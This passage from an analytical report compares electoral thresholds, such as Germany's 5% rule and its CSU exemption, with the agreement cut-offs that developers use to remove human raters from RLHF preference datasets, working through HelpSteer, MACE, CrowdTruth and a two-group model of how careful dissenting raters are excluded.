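EU governments have since tried to settle the matter by agreeing in 2018 to require a threshold of at least 2% in constituencies with more than 35 seats, which would include Germany (European Law Blog, 2024). In February 2024 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed as inadmissible the challenges to Germany's approval of this change.

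The court examined the Bundestag's own threshold in July 2024. According to its summary of the ruling, *The 2023 Federal Elections Act is largely compatible with the Basic Law* (2024), the judges still considered 5% suitable for preventing a splintered parliament. But they found, by seven votes to one, that the law went further than necessary in one respect. The CSU runs only in Bavaria, its sister party the CDU runs everywhere else, and their members sit in the Bundestag as a single group. If the CSU fell just below 5% nationally, excluding it would not reduce the number of groups, so the threshold would not serve its purpose.

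*Das Bundesverfassungsgericht über Wahlrecht und Demokratie*, by the German civil liberties organization Humanistische Union, criticizes the court for lifting the threshold only for the CSU. But the ruling follows from the court's reasoning. Other small parties, however many people voted for them, would form parliamentary groups of their own, which the threshold is supposed to prevent.

### Five safeguards and their costs

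Some countries exempt parties that represent national minorities from the threshold. Germany does this for its Danish minority, among others. In the 2025 election, each seat required about 68,000 votes, but because of rounding, an exempt party could win its first seat with about 34,000. An ordinary party needed almost 2.5 million votes to enter parliament.

The drawback of exempting minority parties is that the state has to decide which minorities count. Turkish law at the time of the Yumak case forbade parties to claim that the country had national, religious or linguistic minorities, so it could hardly have exempted a Kurdish party. Exemptions also don't help people who are a minority only in their opinions.

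Germany's basic mandate clause gives a party below 5% its full share of seats if its candidates win at least three constituencies. The governing parties abolished the clause in 2023. Behnke, in *Die Grundmandatsklausel und Moral*, notes the fierce opposition to this step, which threatened the survival of the CSU and the Left in parliament. Germany's constitutional court restored the clause in 2024, pending a new law from the Bundestag.

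In 2021 the clause gave the Left 39 seats with 4.9% of the vote, according to Aussiedlerbote's *What You Need to Know About the New Right to Vote*. If the party had won two constituencies instead of three, it would have kept only those two seats. The clause thus softens the national threshold by adding a second one, and it favors parties whose voters live close together. BSW won a slightly larger share of the national vote in 2025 than the Left had in 2021, but it did not win three constituencies and got no seats.

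With a **spare vote**, voters name a second choice, which counts if their first choice misses the threshold. In the six-party example, B and C would win 53 seats between them if E's supporters named B and F's named C. That would return the majority to the camp that most voters chose. Supporters of small parties no longer have to guess from the polls whether their vote will be wasted, and the official results still show how many people preferred E or F.

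Neither party gets a seat, however, so their own policies may still have no advocate in parliament. The count is also slower, since officials must know the national result before they can transfer votes. In *Mehr Demokratie dank Ersatzstimme*, a conference volume by Benken, Beck and colleagues, Barlet argues that the present threshold is unconstitutional because the spare vote would serve the same purpose and do less harm. Germany's last governing coalition proposed a version of the idea, but the opportunity passed when parliament adopted its 2023 reform.

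**Joint lists.** Parties that would miss the threshold alone can pool their votes. Turkey banned formal joint lists, so small parties ran candidates on larger parties' lists and split off after the election. Because of this, only 0.5% of votes in 1991 went to parties that won no seats, despite the 10% threshold. The pro-Kurdish party of the time won 18 seats on another party's list.

The larger party decides which candidates to accept, and voters may not know whom they are helping to elect. Governments can also make the method almost useless by setting a higher threshold for alliances. The Czech rule at the time of the Yumak case required 5% for each party in an alliance, so E and F would have needed 10% together and failed with 9%.

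Democracies can limit the damage by lowering the threshold or applying it regionally. In the six-party example, a 4.5% threshold would give E five seats and its camp a majority of 51 to 49. F would still win no seats, and B and C would depend on E to govern, which is the kind of dependence thresholds are meant to prevent.

Even a low threshold can leave many voters unrepresented when votes are scattered across many parties. Ukraine had a 3% threshold in 2006, and 22% of voters still went unrepresented, according to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. That is a larger share than in Germany in 2025, where the threshold was 5%.

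A country can also apply the threshold region by region. *Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zur Wahlrechtsreform 2023* (2024), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, lists this among the changes that Germany's Constitutional Court left open. In Spain's Canary Islands, a party needed either 6% of the vote across the islands or 30% on one of them. A similar rule in Turkey would have helped DEHAP, which won 46% of the vote in Şırnak, but it would not help a party with 4% support in every region.

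## How are raters and ratings cut for low agreement in practice?

An electoral threshold takes effect at one point, when officials turn votes into seats. An agreement cut-off can apply to a rater, a single rating or a whole item, and the choice matters for minority views. Dov, for example, read every pair carefully but matched Ana on only half of them. If developers remove Dov as a rater, they also lose his ratings on the pairs where everyone agreed. If they remove only his outlying ratings, they keep those ratings but lose his dissent. If they drop the contested items altogether, they lose the majority's ratings of those items as well as Dov's, so the reward model learns nothing from them.

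Most of the filtering rules that developers have documented compare a rater's answers with someone else's. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* instead proposes excluding raters, responses and items where people's own answers are inconsistent.

### Cutting raters

In a well-documented early case, OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors for InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Applicants flagged sensitive content and ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. The researchers also graded responses that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts, and asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The "soft cutoffs" were 75% agreement on flags and comparisons and 6 out of 7 for the written responses, but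 the final choice was subjective.

The 75% referred to agreement with the researchers, not with other applicants, so an applicant could fail with opinions that most other applicants shared. The raters OpenAI hired agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, less than the 77.3% in a comparison group from the same vendors that was hired without the test.

*HPSv3* (2025), which deals with preferences between AI-generated images, describes a similar entrance test. Twenty professional artists labeled 600 pairs of images, and each new rater had to match their labels on at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs. Someone who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of passing. But someone who would match the artists on 80% of pairs in the long run still has a 37% chance of failing, because 20 pairs are too few to measure agreement precisely.

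Developers can also reduce disagreement by having raters discuss their ratings. For the video dataset in *Reward Lightning* (2026), five professionals independently rated a trial batch of 200 pairs, then discussed their conflicts to agree on common standards. They repeated this until their agreement stabilized. Such a discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also persuade a dissenting rater to adopt the majority's standard before the real work begins, which leaves no dissent for a later cut-off to remove. The researchers also used 5% of the pairs as hidden tests and discarded all data from any rater who failed them.

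### Cutting ratings and items

Nvidia's detailed published rules for its HelpSteer datasets combine all the levels of filtering. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. If the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people scored the response, and the team kept only the three ratings that agreed most.

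Suppose the first three raters score a response 4, 1 and 3. The gap is 3 points, so the team recruits two more raters, who give it 4 and 0. All five scores average 2.4, but the team keeps only the closest three, 4, 3 and 4, which average 3.67. Two of the five raters thought the response was poor, but the dataset records it as very good. If the second rater had given it a 2 instead of a 1, the gap would have been only 2 points and all three original scores would have counted, because the rule can remove scores only when the first three raters disagree strongly.

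The vendor, Scale AI, also removed raters whom it considered untrusted or who consistently had low agreement with others. Finally, Wang and colleagues dropped the items, about 10%, on which the remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. They chose this limit as a compromise between reducing noise and keeping data, since they accept that some differences reflect personal preference and not misunderstanding.

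About half of all annotations were left out of the dataset, and the numerical rules seem to account for less than half of that loss. Each item had 3.41 raters on average, which suggests that about a fifth of the items went to five raters. If that average covers all submitted ratings, keeping three ratings per item and dropping a tenth of the items would remove only about 21% of the ratings. The rest of the loss would have to come from the reviews and the removal of raters, and the team describes its rule for removing raters without giving a number.

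Nvidia used a stricter procedure when it asked raters to compare two responses directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The team again kept the three closest scores, and it dropped the pair if the highest and lowest of these were more than 2 points apart. For example, if the scores were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the team would drop the pair.

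The team then averaged the remaining scores for each pair, rounded the average to a whole number and excluded every pair that rounded to 0. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0, so a pair with these scores would also be excluded, although two of the three raters preferred the first response. The two steps together removed about three in ten pairs.

As a result, the remaining raters agree on the better response for every pair used to train the reward model. Because the scale has no zero, raters who prefer different responses give scores at least 2 points apart. The only such split that survives the first step is between −1 and 1, and these pairs are excluded from training because they always round to 0.

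The same is true of the training data in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which has more than 40,000 pairs judged by over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. The rules are nearly identical, except that the published dataset includes pairs that round to 0, which the team leaves out only when it trains reward models. The team says raters may disagree widely because the task was too subjective or because some of them missed something important. In the second case, the raters who noticed it may be the ones whose ratings the team discards as outliers.

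Other projects cut items without first trimming the ratings. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark that tests reward models on text, images and other media, a small group of PhD students compared responses using a written criterion for each item. The researchers removed the 15% of samples on which the students could not reach a consensus. The image project HPSv3 had 9 to 19 people judge each pair in its main dataset and trained only on pairs with a confidence level above 95%. If confidence here means the share of raters who chose the winning image, a single dissenter would exclude a pair, since 18 out of 19 is only 94.7%.

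### How trimming raises agreement

Dataset builders often cite high agreement as evidence of quality, but Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) point out in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* that removing the raters who agree least always improves the overall score, regardless of the quality of their work. There is also no natural place to stop, because removing the next outlier improves the score again.

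Removing individual ratings raises agreement even more. If five raters choose between two options by tossing coins, any two of them agree on about half the items. But at least three of the five must give the same answer on each item, so keeping only the three closest ratings per item raises agreement among these random ratings to 100% and kappa to 1.

A longer scale does not solve the problem. On a scale from 0 to 4, the closest three of five scores are never more than 2 points apart. The middle score divides the range into two parts that total at most 4 points, so at least one part covers 2 points or less. Five random scores therefore always include three that meet HelpSteer2's limit. If five people scored every item at random and only the closest three scores counted, weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more heavily, would be about 0.8.

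HelpSteer2's own figures, measured with that version of kappa, rose in two stages. For helpfulness, kappa went from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. The table shows how much each stage added:

| Quality | At first | Rise after clearer guidelines, trimming and removal of raters | Rise after dropping items | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | +0.241 | +0.085 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | +0.243 | +0.078 | 0.793 |
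| Coherence | 0.169 | +0.218 | +0.041 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | +0.123 | +0.011 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | +0.194 | +0.012 | 0.548 |

These raters were clearly not guessing, because only about a fifth of the items seem to have needed extra raters, whereas three random scores would differ by more than 2 points 48% of the time. Part of the first increase may also be a real improvement, because the team clarified how its guidelines applied to difficult cases. The published figures do not separate this improvement from the effect of removing ratings and raters.

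The second increase is easier to interpret, because the team dropped items only for disagreement about helpfulness. Agreement on helpfulness rose, and agreement on correctness, which has a 0.94 correlation with helpfulness, rose almost as much. Agreement hardly rose for complexity and verbosity, which have little to do with helpfulness. If the dropped items had mostly contained careless work, agreement on all five qualities should have improved noticeably. This suggests that the cut mainly removed items on which people disagreed about helpfulness.

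In HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa was 0.489 for the raw ratings. It rose to 0.843 when the team kept the three closest ratings for each pair and dropped pairs with large gaps between ratings, and to 0.878 when it also excluded pairs whose rating rounded to 0. Nobody re-rated anything, so the whole increase came from deletion. HelpSteer3-Preference reports a kappa of 0.890, also after trimming. It credits strict recruitment and the removal of underperforming raters as well as the trimming, but we cannot tell from that figure how much each contributed.

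### Three ways to score a rater

To remove raters, developers need a score that ranks them. The simplest is a rater's average kappa with everyone else. Here are the values for the four raters from the earlier example:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dov | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Ben | 0.35 | – | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Carla | 0 | −0.20 | – | 0.20 | 0 |
| Dov | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 | – | 0 |

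*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) compares several scoring methods, ranking raters in this way and removing a chosen number from the bottom. Removing one rater here would drop Ben, who agrees with Ana more than anyone else does, and keep Carla, who tossed a coin. Such accidents would be rarer with more raters and items, but Dov's score would still depend on how many people in the pool shared his views.

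**MACE**, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, estimates the correct answers and the reliability of the raters at the same time. Hovy and colleagues assume that a rater does one of two things with each item: give the correct answer, or "spam", which means answering out of habit without regard to the item. Each rater has a trust score θ, the probability of not spamming. For a question with two options and a rater who picks either equally often when spamming, the chance of a correct answer is:

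P(correct) = θ + (1 − θ) / 2

Suppose Ana has a trust score of 0.9, while Carla and Dov have 0.3 each. Their chances of being correct are then 95%, 65% and 65%. If Ana answers A and the other two answer B, the odds in favor of A are (0.95/0.05) / (0.65/0.35)², or about 5.5 to 1. A has an 85% chance of being correct, even though the majority chose B.

MACE next calculates the probability that each rater was not spamming on this item, which is 80% for Ana and 7% each for Carla and Dov. A rater's new trust score is essentially the average of these probabilities over all the items that person answered. The program then uses the new trust scores to estimate the correct answers again, and repeats the process for 50 rounds. It does this from 100 different random starting guesses and keeps the solution that best explains the ratings.

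MACE also estimates which answers each rater tends to give regardless of the item. A rater who always answers "harmless" will often agree with careful raters if most items are harmless. The habit explains those matches, and the rater's answers on harmful items show that they aren't responding to the content.

MACE assumes that any rater who tries will find the correct answer, which Hovy and colleagues admit is unrealistic. If Dov considers an item carefully but gives a different answer from the one MACE estimates, the model treats that answer as spam.

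MACE was designed to give unreliable raters less weight, but researchers also use its scores as a cut-off for excluding them. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) studied common-sense judgments about how long situations last, with five online workers answering each task. The researchers scored the workers with MACE and repeatedly filtered out unreliable responses. After filtering, Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle many raters, was 0.68. The researchers also used AI models as raters and excluded two, Qwen 2.5 and GPT5-mini, because their kappas were below 0.2.

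**CrowdTruth** is a reaction against treating all disagreement between raters as error. An ambiguous item or an unclear answer option can also cause disagreement, so *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) scores the raters, items and answer options together.

The method begins by measuring how similar two people's answers to an item are. When each person picks one option, similarity is 1 if they picked the same one and 0 if they did not. An item's score is the average similarity between all pairs of people who rated it. A rater's score is the product of two averages:

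rater score = similarity to other individuals × similarity to the others' combined answers

Items with high scores count more toward a rater's score, and raters with high scores count more toward an item's score. Because each score depends on the others, the program starts them all at 1 and recalculates them until they stop changing.

The penalty for disagreement depends on the item. In an example from *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021), 19 of 20 people choose one answer and the last person chooses another. Of the 190 pairs of raters, 171 agree, so the item's score in the first round is 0.90. If the 20 people had split evenly over ten answers, only ten pairs would agree and the score would be 0.05. The first item counts about 17 times as much toward a rater's score as the second would.

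CrowdTruth therefore penalizes Dov less for disagreeing on items that divide the whole pool, and most when he is the only one who disagrees. That is reasonable if the other 19 people are right. But if the item contains a coded insult that only Dov recognizes, the method treats the agreement of the other 19 as a sign that the item is clear and penalizes him heavily, even though he is right.

For an earlier version of the method, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, 2018) mark people as spammers if their agreement scores fall outside the standard deviation for the task. They say the aim is to find people in constant disagreement, not to punish dissent from the majority, and they check a sample of the results by hand. But the cutoff is relative to the other raters' scores, so if scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of raters will be more than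 one standard deviation below the average, no matter how good the pool is.

### What AI companies disclose

Much less is known about the data behind commercial chat assistants. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found the filtering of preference data "very under-specified". Most of the details come from papers published in 2022 and 2023. For Google's Gemini and Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, Chalkidis found no information on whether the developers filtered their preference data.

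Agreement cut-offs were not universal in the older papers. Anthropic reported in 2022 that it did not filter workers by agreement or other direct measures of label quality, and hoped to benefit from the diversity of their judgments. It did exclude comparisons where the rater expressed only the weakest available preference. Meta reported using all its preference data for Llama 3's reward model except pairs whose responses were too similar.

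Research groups still publish their rules for cutting raters and ratings, as the video and duration studies from 2026 show, but the companies now disclose less. According to Chalkidis, the developers of Claude 4 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, do not explain in their documents whether or how they used human preference data.

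## Does an agreement cut-off work like an electoral threshold?

An election law states how much support a party needs, but an agreement cut-off states only how often a rater has to match the others. The model below, developed for this report, calculates how large a group must be for its members to meet the cut-off. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated a similar pool of raters, split 80/20 between two groups, to test ways of combining ratings, but did not apply a cut-off.

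### A model with two groups

Suppose every item has two possible answers. Two groups of raters hold opposite views on a share c of the items, the contested ones, and all raters hold the same view on the rest. With probability e, a rater mistakenly reports the opposite of their own view.

Two raters with the same view give the same answer if neither slips or both do. The probability of this is

a = (1 − e)² + e²

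If raters slip on 5% of items, a is 90.5%. Two raters with opposite views match only if exactly one of them slips, which has a probability of 1 − a, or 9.5%.

Now compare a rater with a random colleague from the same pool. The rater's own group makes up a share g of that pool. On uncontested items the two agree with probability a. On contested items the colleague shares the rater's view with probability g and holds the opposite view with probability 1 − g. Expected agreement over all items is therefore

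(1 − c)a + c[ga + (1 − g)(1 − a)] = a − c(1 − g)(2a − 1)

On the right-hand side, a is the rate at which two raters would agree if slips were the only source of disagreement. The rater and the colleague hold opposite views on a share c(1 − g) of the items, and on each of these the chance of a match drops from a to 1 − a, a loss of 2a − 1.

Suppose 30% of items are contested and the minority makes up 15% of the pool:

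minority member: 0.905 − 0.30 × 0.85 × 0.81 = 69.8%

majority member: 0.905 − 0.30 × 0.15 × 0.81 = 86.9%

A majority member who slips three times as often, on 15% of items, matches a careful colleague with the same view 81.5% of the time instead of 90.5%. Replacing a with 0.815 gives 78.7%.

| Rater | Slips on | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, majority view | 5% of items | 86.9% |
| Careless, majority view | 15% of items | 78.7% |
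| Careful, minority view | 5% of items | 69.8% |
| Careless, minority view | 15% of items | 65.4% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% of items | 50.0% |

A 75% cut-off removes the coin-tosser, as it should, but it keeps the careless majority member and drops every careful dissenter. In a pool of only careful raters, removing the minority raises average agreement from 84.3% to 90.5%, although nobody has become more careful. Fleisig and colleagues warn that real filters can backfire in the same way.

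Majority members can mislabel 19% of items before their agreement falls below 75%, and about 26% before they score as low as a careful dissenter. Moving the cut-off does not help, because any level that removes the careless majority member also removes the careful dissenter. The careful dissenter scores higher than the careless majority member only if fewer than about 15% of items are contested.

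More elaborate scores can also make dissenting raters look careless. In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, MACE's estimates of rater reliability correlated at 0.58 with true reliability, compared with 0.81 for a method that used each rater's group membership.

### The implied threshold

The implied threshold is the share of the pool that a group needs for its members to survive. To find it, set expected agreement equal to the cut-off t and solve for g:

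g* = 1 − (a − t) / (c(2a − 1))

With a 75% cut-off and 30% of items contested, this is 1 − 0.155/0.243, or 36%, more than three times Turkey's 10% threshold.

There is no implied threshold if c is below (a − t)/(2a − 1), about 19% here. Even a lone dissenter then passes, because too few items are contested to pull their score below 75%.

The table shows how strongly the result depends on both numbers:

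| Contested items | 70% cut-off | 75% cut-off | 80% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | none | none | 14% |
| 24% | none | 20% | 46% |
| 30% | 16% | 36% | 57% |
| 39% | 35% | 51% | 67% |

A cut-off can remove everybody when the implied threshold is above 50%. If 30% of items are contested and the cut-off is 80%, a pool of raters split 55 to 45 would lose both groups.

Two of these rows match the overall disagreement rates in HelpSteer2 (24%) and MultiPref (39%). Zhang and colleagues also counted the pairs on which raters significantly preferred different responses. By that narrower standard, only 15% of HelpSteer2 and 11% of MultiPref were contested, and a 75% cut-off would remove no careful dissenters. The harm from the cut-off therefore depends on how much of the recorded disagreement reflects real differences in outlook.

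Counting split items does not answer that question. In the model with 30% contested items and four raters per item, about 30% of items would show a split, but more than two fifths of those splits would come from slips on uncontested items. A similar share of the contested items would show no split because all four raters agreed by chance.

Some developers set the cut-off relative to the pool, for example by removing everyone more than one standard deviation below the average score. In the model, that rule removes any minority smaller than 50%, however few items are contested. If the minority makes up a share g of the pool, its score is below the average by (1 − g) times the gap between the two groups, and the standard deviation is √(g(1 − g)) times that gap. The first is larger whenever g is below one half. In a real pool, differences in care and luck spread the scores out further, so a small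 gap between groups would matter less.

### What the model leaves out

The percentages above are expected values, which a developer could observe only with a very large number of items. If each rater's score comes from 20 comparisons, about 41% of careful minority members would reach 75% by luck, while 4% of careful majority members would fall below it. A careless majority member would pass 76% of the time. With 400 comparisons, fewer than 2% of careful minority members would pass.

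The model also uses raw agreement instead of kappa. If both answers are equally common, this doesn't change who is removed, because kappa is then twice the raw agreement minus 1. Careful minority raters have a kappa of 0.40, careless majority raters 0.57 and careful majority raters 0.74, so a kappa cut-off of 0.5 removes the same people. If one answer is much more common than the other, the results could differ.

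The division into two camps is a more serious simplification. The formula still works for pools that don't divide this way if c(1 − g) is replaced by the share of colleagues who hold the opposite view on an average item. A careful rater passes a 75% cut-off if that share is at most 19%. In the example, the share is 25.5% for minority raters and 4.5% for majority raters.

If 30% of items still split 85 to 15 but different people are in the minority each time, average agreement is again 84.3%. Every careful rater now scores about that average, so none is removed. The cut-off therefore removes careful people only when the same people repeatedly hold the minority view. Coyne notes that many find majority rule easier to accept when voting covers a range of issues, since people who lose on one may win on another. An agreement cut-off is most likely to remove raters who are seldom in the majority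 on disputed items.

A group's size doesn't affect its raters' scores if researchers compare raters with the researchers' own labels, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. If the researchers make mistakes as often as the raters, raters who share the researchers' view on contested items score 90.5% and the others score 66.2%, even if the others are 85% of the pool. The cut-off then doesn't work like an electoral threshold, because passing it depends on agreeing with the researchers rather than on support among raters.

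Finally, the model covers only two sources of disagreement, opposing camps and careless raters, and there are others. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, studied three datasets in which raters named the emotions in texts. In one, three research assistants labeled 1,677 short passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One assistant named an emotion in only 184, so much of the apparent disagreement was missing data. In another, with 82 raters, some people habitually applied more labels than others. Öhman and colleagues conclude that similar overall levels of disagreement can come from very different processes.

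### Where the likeness holds

Under both rules, a small difference in size can decide whether a group is represented or excluded. In the example, a group with 35% of the pool scores 74.7% and loses all its members, while one with 37% scores 75.2% and keeps them all. With a 5% legal threshold, a few extra votes can bring a party about 5% of the seats, whereas the slightly larger group in the example gains more than a third of the ratings. When each rater has judged only a few items, chance differences in their scores make the share of members kept rise gradually with group size instead of jumping from none to all.

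The cut-off also gives the raters who remain a larger share of the ratings. In the example, the majority goes from 85% to 100%. If shares of the original pool count as votes and shares of the remaining ratings count as seats, the Gallagher index is 15, compared with about 6.5 for Germany's 2025 election and about 27 for Turkey's in 2002.

A cut-off can even reverse an outcome, just as two parties with 47% of the vote won 52 of 100 seats under a threshold. This can happen only if the majority is divided on some other question, since with just two groups the larger one wins either way. Suppose that on a few additional items, 45% of the pool prefers response A and 55% prefers B. The cut-off removes the minority, who make up 15% of the pool and all prefer B, because of their ratings on other items. A then leads with 53% of the remaining ratings.

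### Where it breaks down

A legal threshold is a published number that applies equally to every party. The threshold implied by an agreement cut-off depends on the share of contested items and on how often raters make mistakes, so the same 75% cut-off could set no minimum group size on one dataset and require a group to make up half the pool on another. The developers who choose the cut-off may not know what threshold it implies.

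Unlike parties and voters facing an electoral threshold, raters can rarely adapt to an agreement cut-off, because they form no parties, usually work alone and often do not know the rule.

If raters did know the rule, their best response might make matters worse. A minority member in the example could raise their agreement above 75% by giving the majority's answer on just under a third of the contested items, provided the other raters did not change their behavior. The rater would keep their place, but some of their ratings would be false. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) argue in *Distributional Preference Learning* that even without a cut-off, raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the reward model.

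Removing a rater also discards that rater's judgments on uncontested items. In the example, the minority supplies 15% of all ratings, made up of 4.5% on contested items and 10.5% on items where everyone holds the same view. Losing the 10.5% does not shift the balance of opinion, but it wastes careful work. Electoral thresholds cause no equivalent loss, because voters whose party misses the threshold have not cast any uncontested votes.

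Election officials report how many votes went to parties that won no seats, but dataset builders rarely report how many ratings they excluded. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref originally included only combined ratings. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual ratings with the dataset builders' support, including those for about 2,000 HelpSteer2 pairs that the builders had excluded for high disagreement. Without such a release, outsiders cannot tell how many of the missing ratings were careless and how many reflected careful disagreement.

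In a parliament with 100 seats, one party can gain a seat only if another loses one. A training dataset need not have a fixed size, so developers can keep a dissenting rater's data without removing anyone else's. Raters' preferences compete only when a reward model has to combine conflicting ratings into one score.

Raters also differ from elected representatives in the source of their authority, since voters choose representatives while companies recruit raters. Coyne argues that any authority raters have to decide how an AI system should behave comes from being a random or representative sample of the public. A cut-off that reduces a 15% minority to zero undermines that claim to authority. This objection does not apply if the raters' job is only to apply the designers' standards.

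Finally, some items have a right answer, and a cut-off can remove the raters who give it. If the 15% minority spotted a falsehood that everyone else missed, 18.5% of the ratings would report it, a few of them by accident. After the cut-off removed that minority, only 5% of the remaining ratings would report it, all by accident.

### Majority labels and pooled comparisons

How much a minority loses through a cut-off depends on how developers combine the ratings that remain. If they store majority labels, a 15% minority loses little, because its answer already has little effect on the labels. On an item with many raters, its answer never becomes the label. With three raters per item, its answer becomes the label by chance on about 9% of contested items, and the cut-off lowers this to less than 1%.

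Ivey and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations without a cut-off. They simulated 150 raters and 500 items, with five ratings per item, and varied the share of items on which the two groups of raters disagreed. Majority vote recovered the larger group's views accurately throughout, but both it and MACE became less accurate for the smaller group as that share rose.

Developers can instead pool the comparisons, which means training on every rater's choice separately. With all raters included, 81.5% of ratings on a contested pair in the example favor the majority's response, so the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.815/0.185), or about 1.5 points. Without the minority raters, 95% favor it and the difference rises to 2.9, the same as for an uncontested pair.

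The majority's response wins in both cases, but the size of its lead can matter. Suppose raters disagree about whether a response should be long, and the shorter response is also clearer, which earns it 2 points. If we add these scores, the shorter response wins only when the minority's ratings count.

Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, have described this difference in terms of voting rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons each response wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a model flexible enough to give every response its own score. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, showed that training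 on majority labels instead follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many alternatives a response beats by majority vote.

The two rules can pick different winners. Imagine seven responses to one prompt. The 85% majority ranks P first and Q second, while the 15% minority ranks Q first and P last:

| | Average share of comparisons won | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|
| P | 85.0% | 6 of 6 |
| Q | 85.8% | 5 of 6 |

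Q wins only 15% of its comparisons with P but all its comparisons with the other five responses. Q gets the highest score if developers pool the comparisons, because it is a compromise that nobody ranks below second, but P gets the highest score if they use majority labels. Removing the minority raters makes P the winner under both methods, so the cut-off changes the result only if developers pool the comparisons. If raters made mistakes at a constant rate, the average scores of P and Q would be closer together but in the same order.

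Whether Q should win is disputed. Xiao and colleagues consider it a flaw when a response that beats every other by majority vote does not come first, and they suggest majority labels as a remedy. But they also worry that a system that always produces the majority's choice ignores minorities. They propose that if three people prefer one response and two prefer another, the system should produce the first 60% of the time and the second 40%.

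Pooling gives minority raters influence in proportion to their numbers, which may still be too little. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The minority then misses information it badly needs, while the majority is spared only a slight inconvenience. Comparisons record which response people prefer but not how much is at stake for them. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that even with unlimited comparisons, no algorithm can reliably recover the average of two people's underlying scores if those people differ.

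Pooling also hides the reason for a small score difference. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. A gap of 1.5 points could mean that 15% of raters hold the opposite view, or that all raters share the same view but make mistakes on 18.5% of items.

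In practice, pooling may help less than the arithmetic suggests. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on all individual ratings instead of majority labels, the average probability the models gave their preferred response fell even on pairs where raters agreed, from 79% to 67% on MultiPref and from 75% to 72% on HelpSteer2. The models were still about as certain on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, so the dissenting ratings had made them less certain in general without teaching them which pairs were disputed.

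Many datasets have only one rater per pair, so there is no majority label to compute. Xiao and colleagues consider this the usual arrangement, because a second rating for each pair would double the cost. In the example, minority members would supply the only rating for 15% of the contested pairs. The reward model learns from many similar pairs, so these ratings can still influence its scores. Developers can still apply an agreement cut-off by giving all raters a shared set of test items. If the cut-off removes the minority raters, their ratings no longer have any influence on the scores.

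Coyne considers it defensible to combine ratings into a single yes-or-no result when raters report facts or apply the designers' standards, but recommends recording the percentage on each side when the ratings are evidence of what a population thinks. In the second case, relaxing the cut-off is not enough if developers then store only majority labels, because dissenting raters would stay in the pool but still have almost no effect on the reward model.

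## What do studies find when low-agreement raters are removed?

In the two-group model above, a 75% cut-off kept careless raters who shared the majority's views and removed careful ones who did not. To see whether real filters do the same, researchers need ratings from before the filtering and independent evidence of who was careless. Such data are rare, and Fleisig and colleagues could use only two of the 22 datasets they considered. Most of the others, including HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, had no record of who the spammers were. Several no longer included the spammers' answers, and in three the builders had removed only one rater.

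### An experiment with known spammers

One of the two usable datasets is DICES-350, in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations on a three-point scale. Its builders had marked 19 of these people as spammers. The other is a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In it, 207 people answered 16 questions about their experience of the work on a seven-point scale. Its builders had marked 40 of them as spammers.

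Fleisig and colleagues scored every rater with MACE, with CrowdTruth, by average kappa and, for comparison, at random. They then removed more and more of the lowest scorers and checked what remained.

The first comparison measured how accurately each method separated spammers from genuine raters. If a developer removes nobody, and so treats everyone as genuine, 104 of the 123 DICES raters (85%) and 167 of the 207 survey respondents (81%) are classified correctly. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a genuine rater subtracts one, so a filter is more accurate than removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

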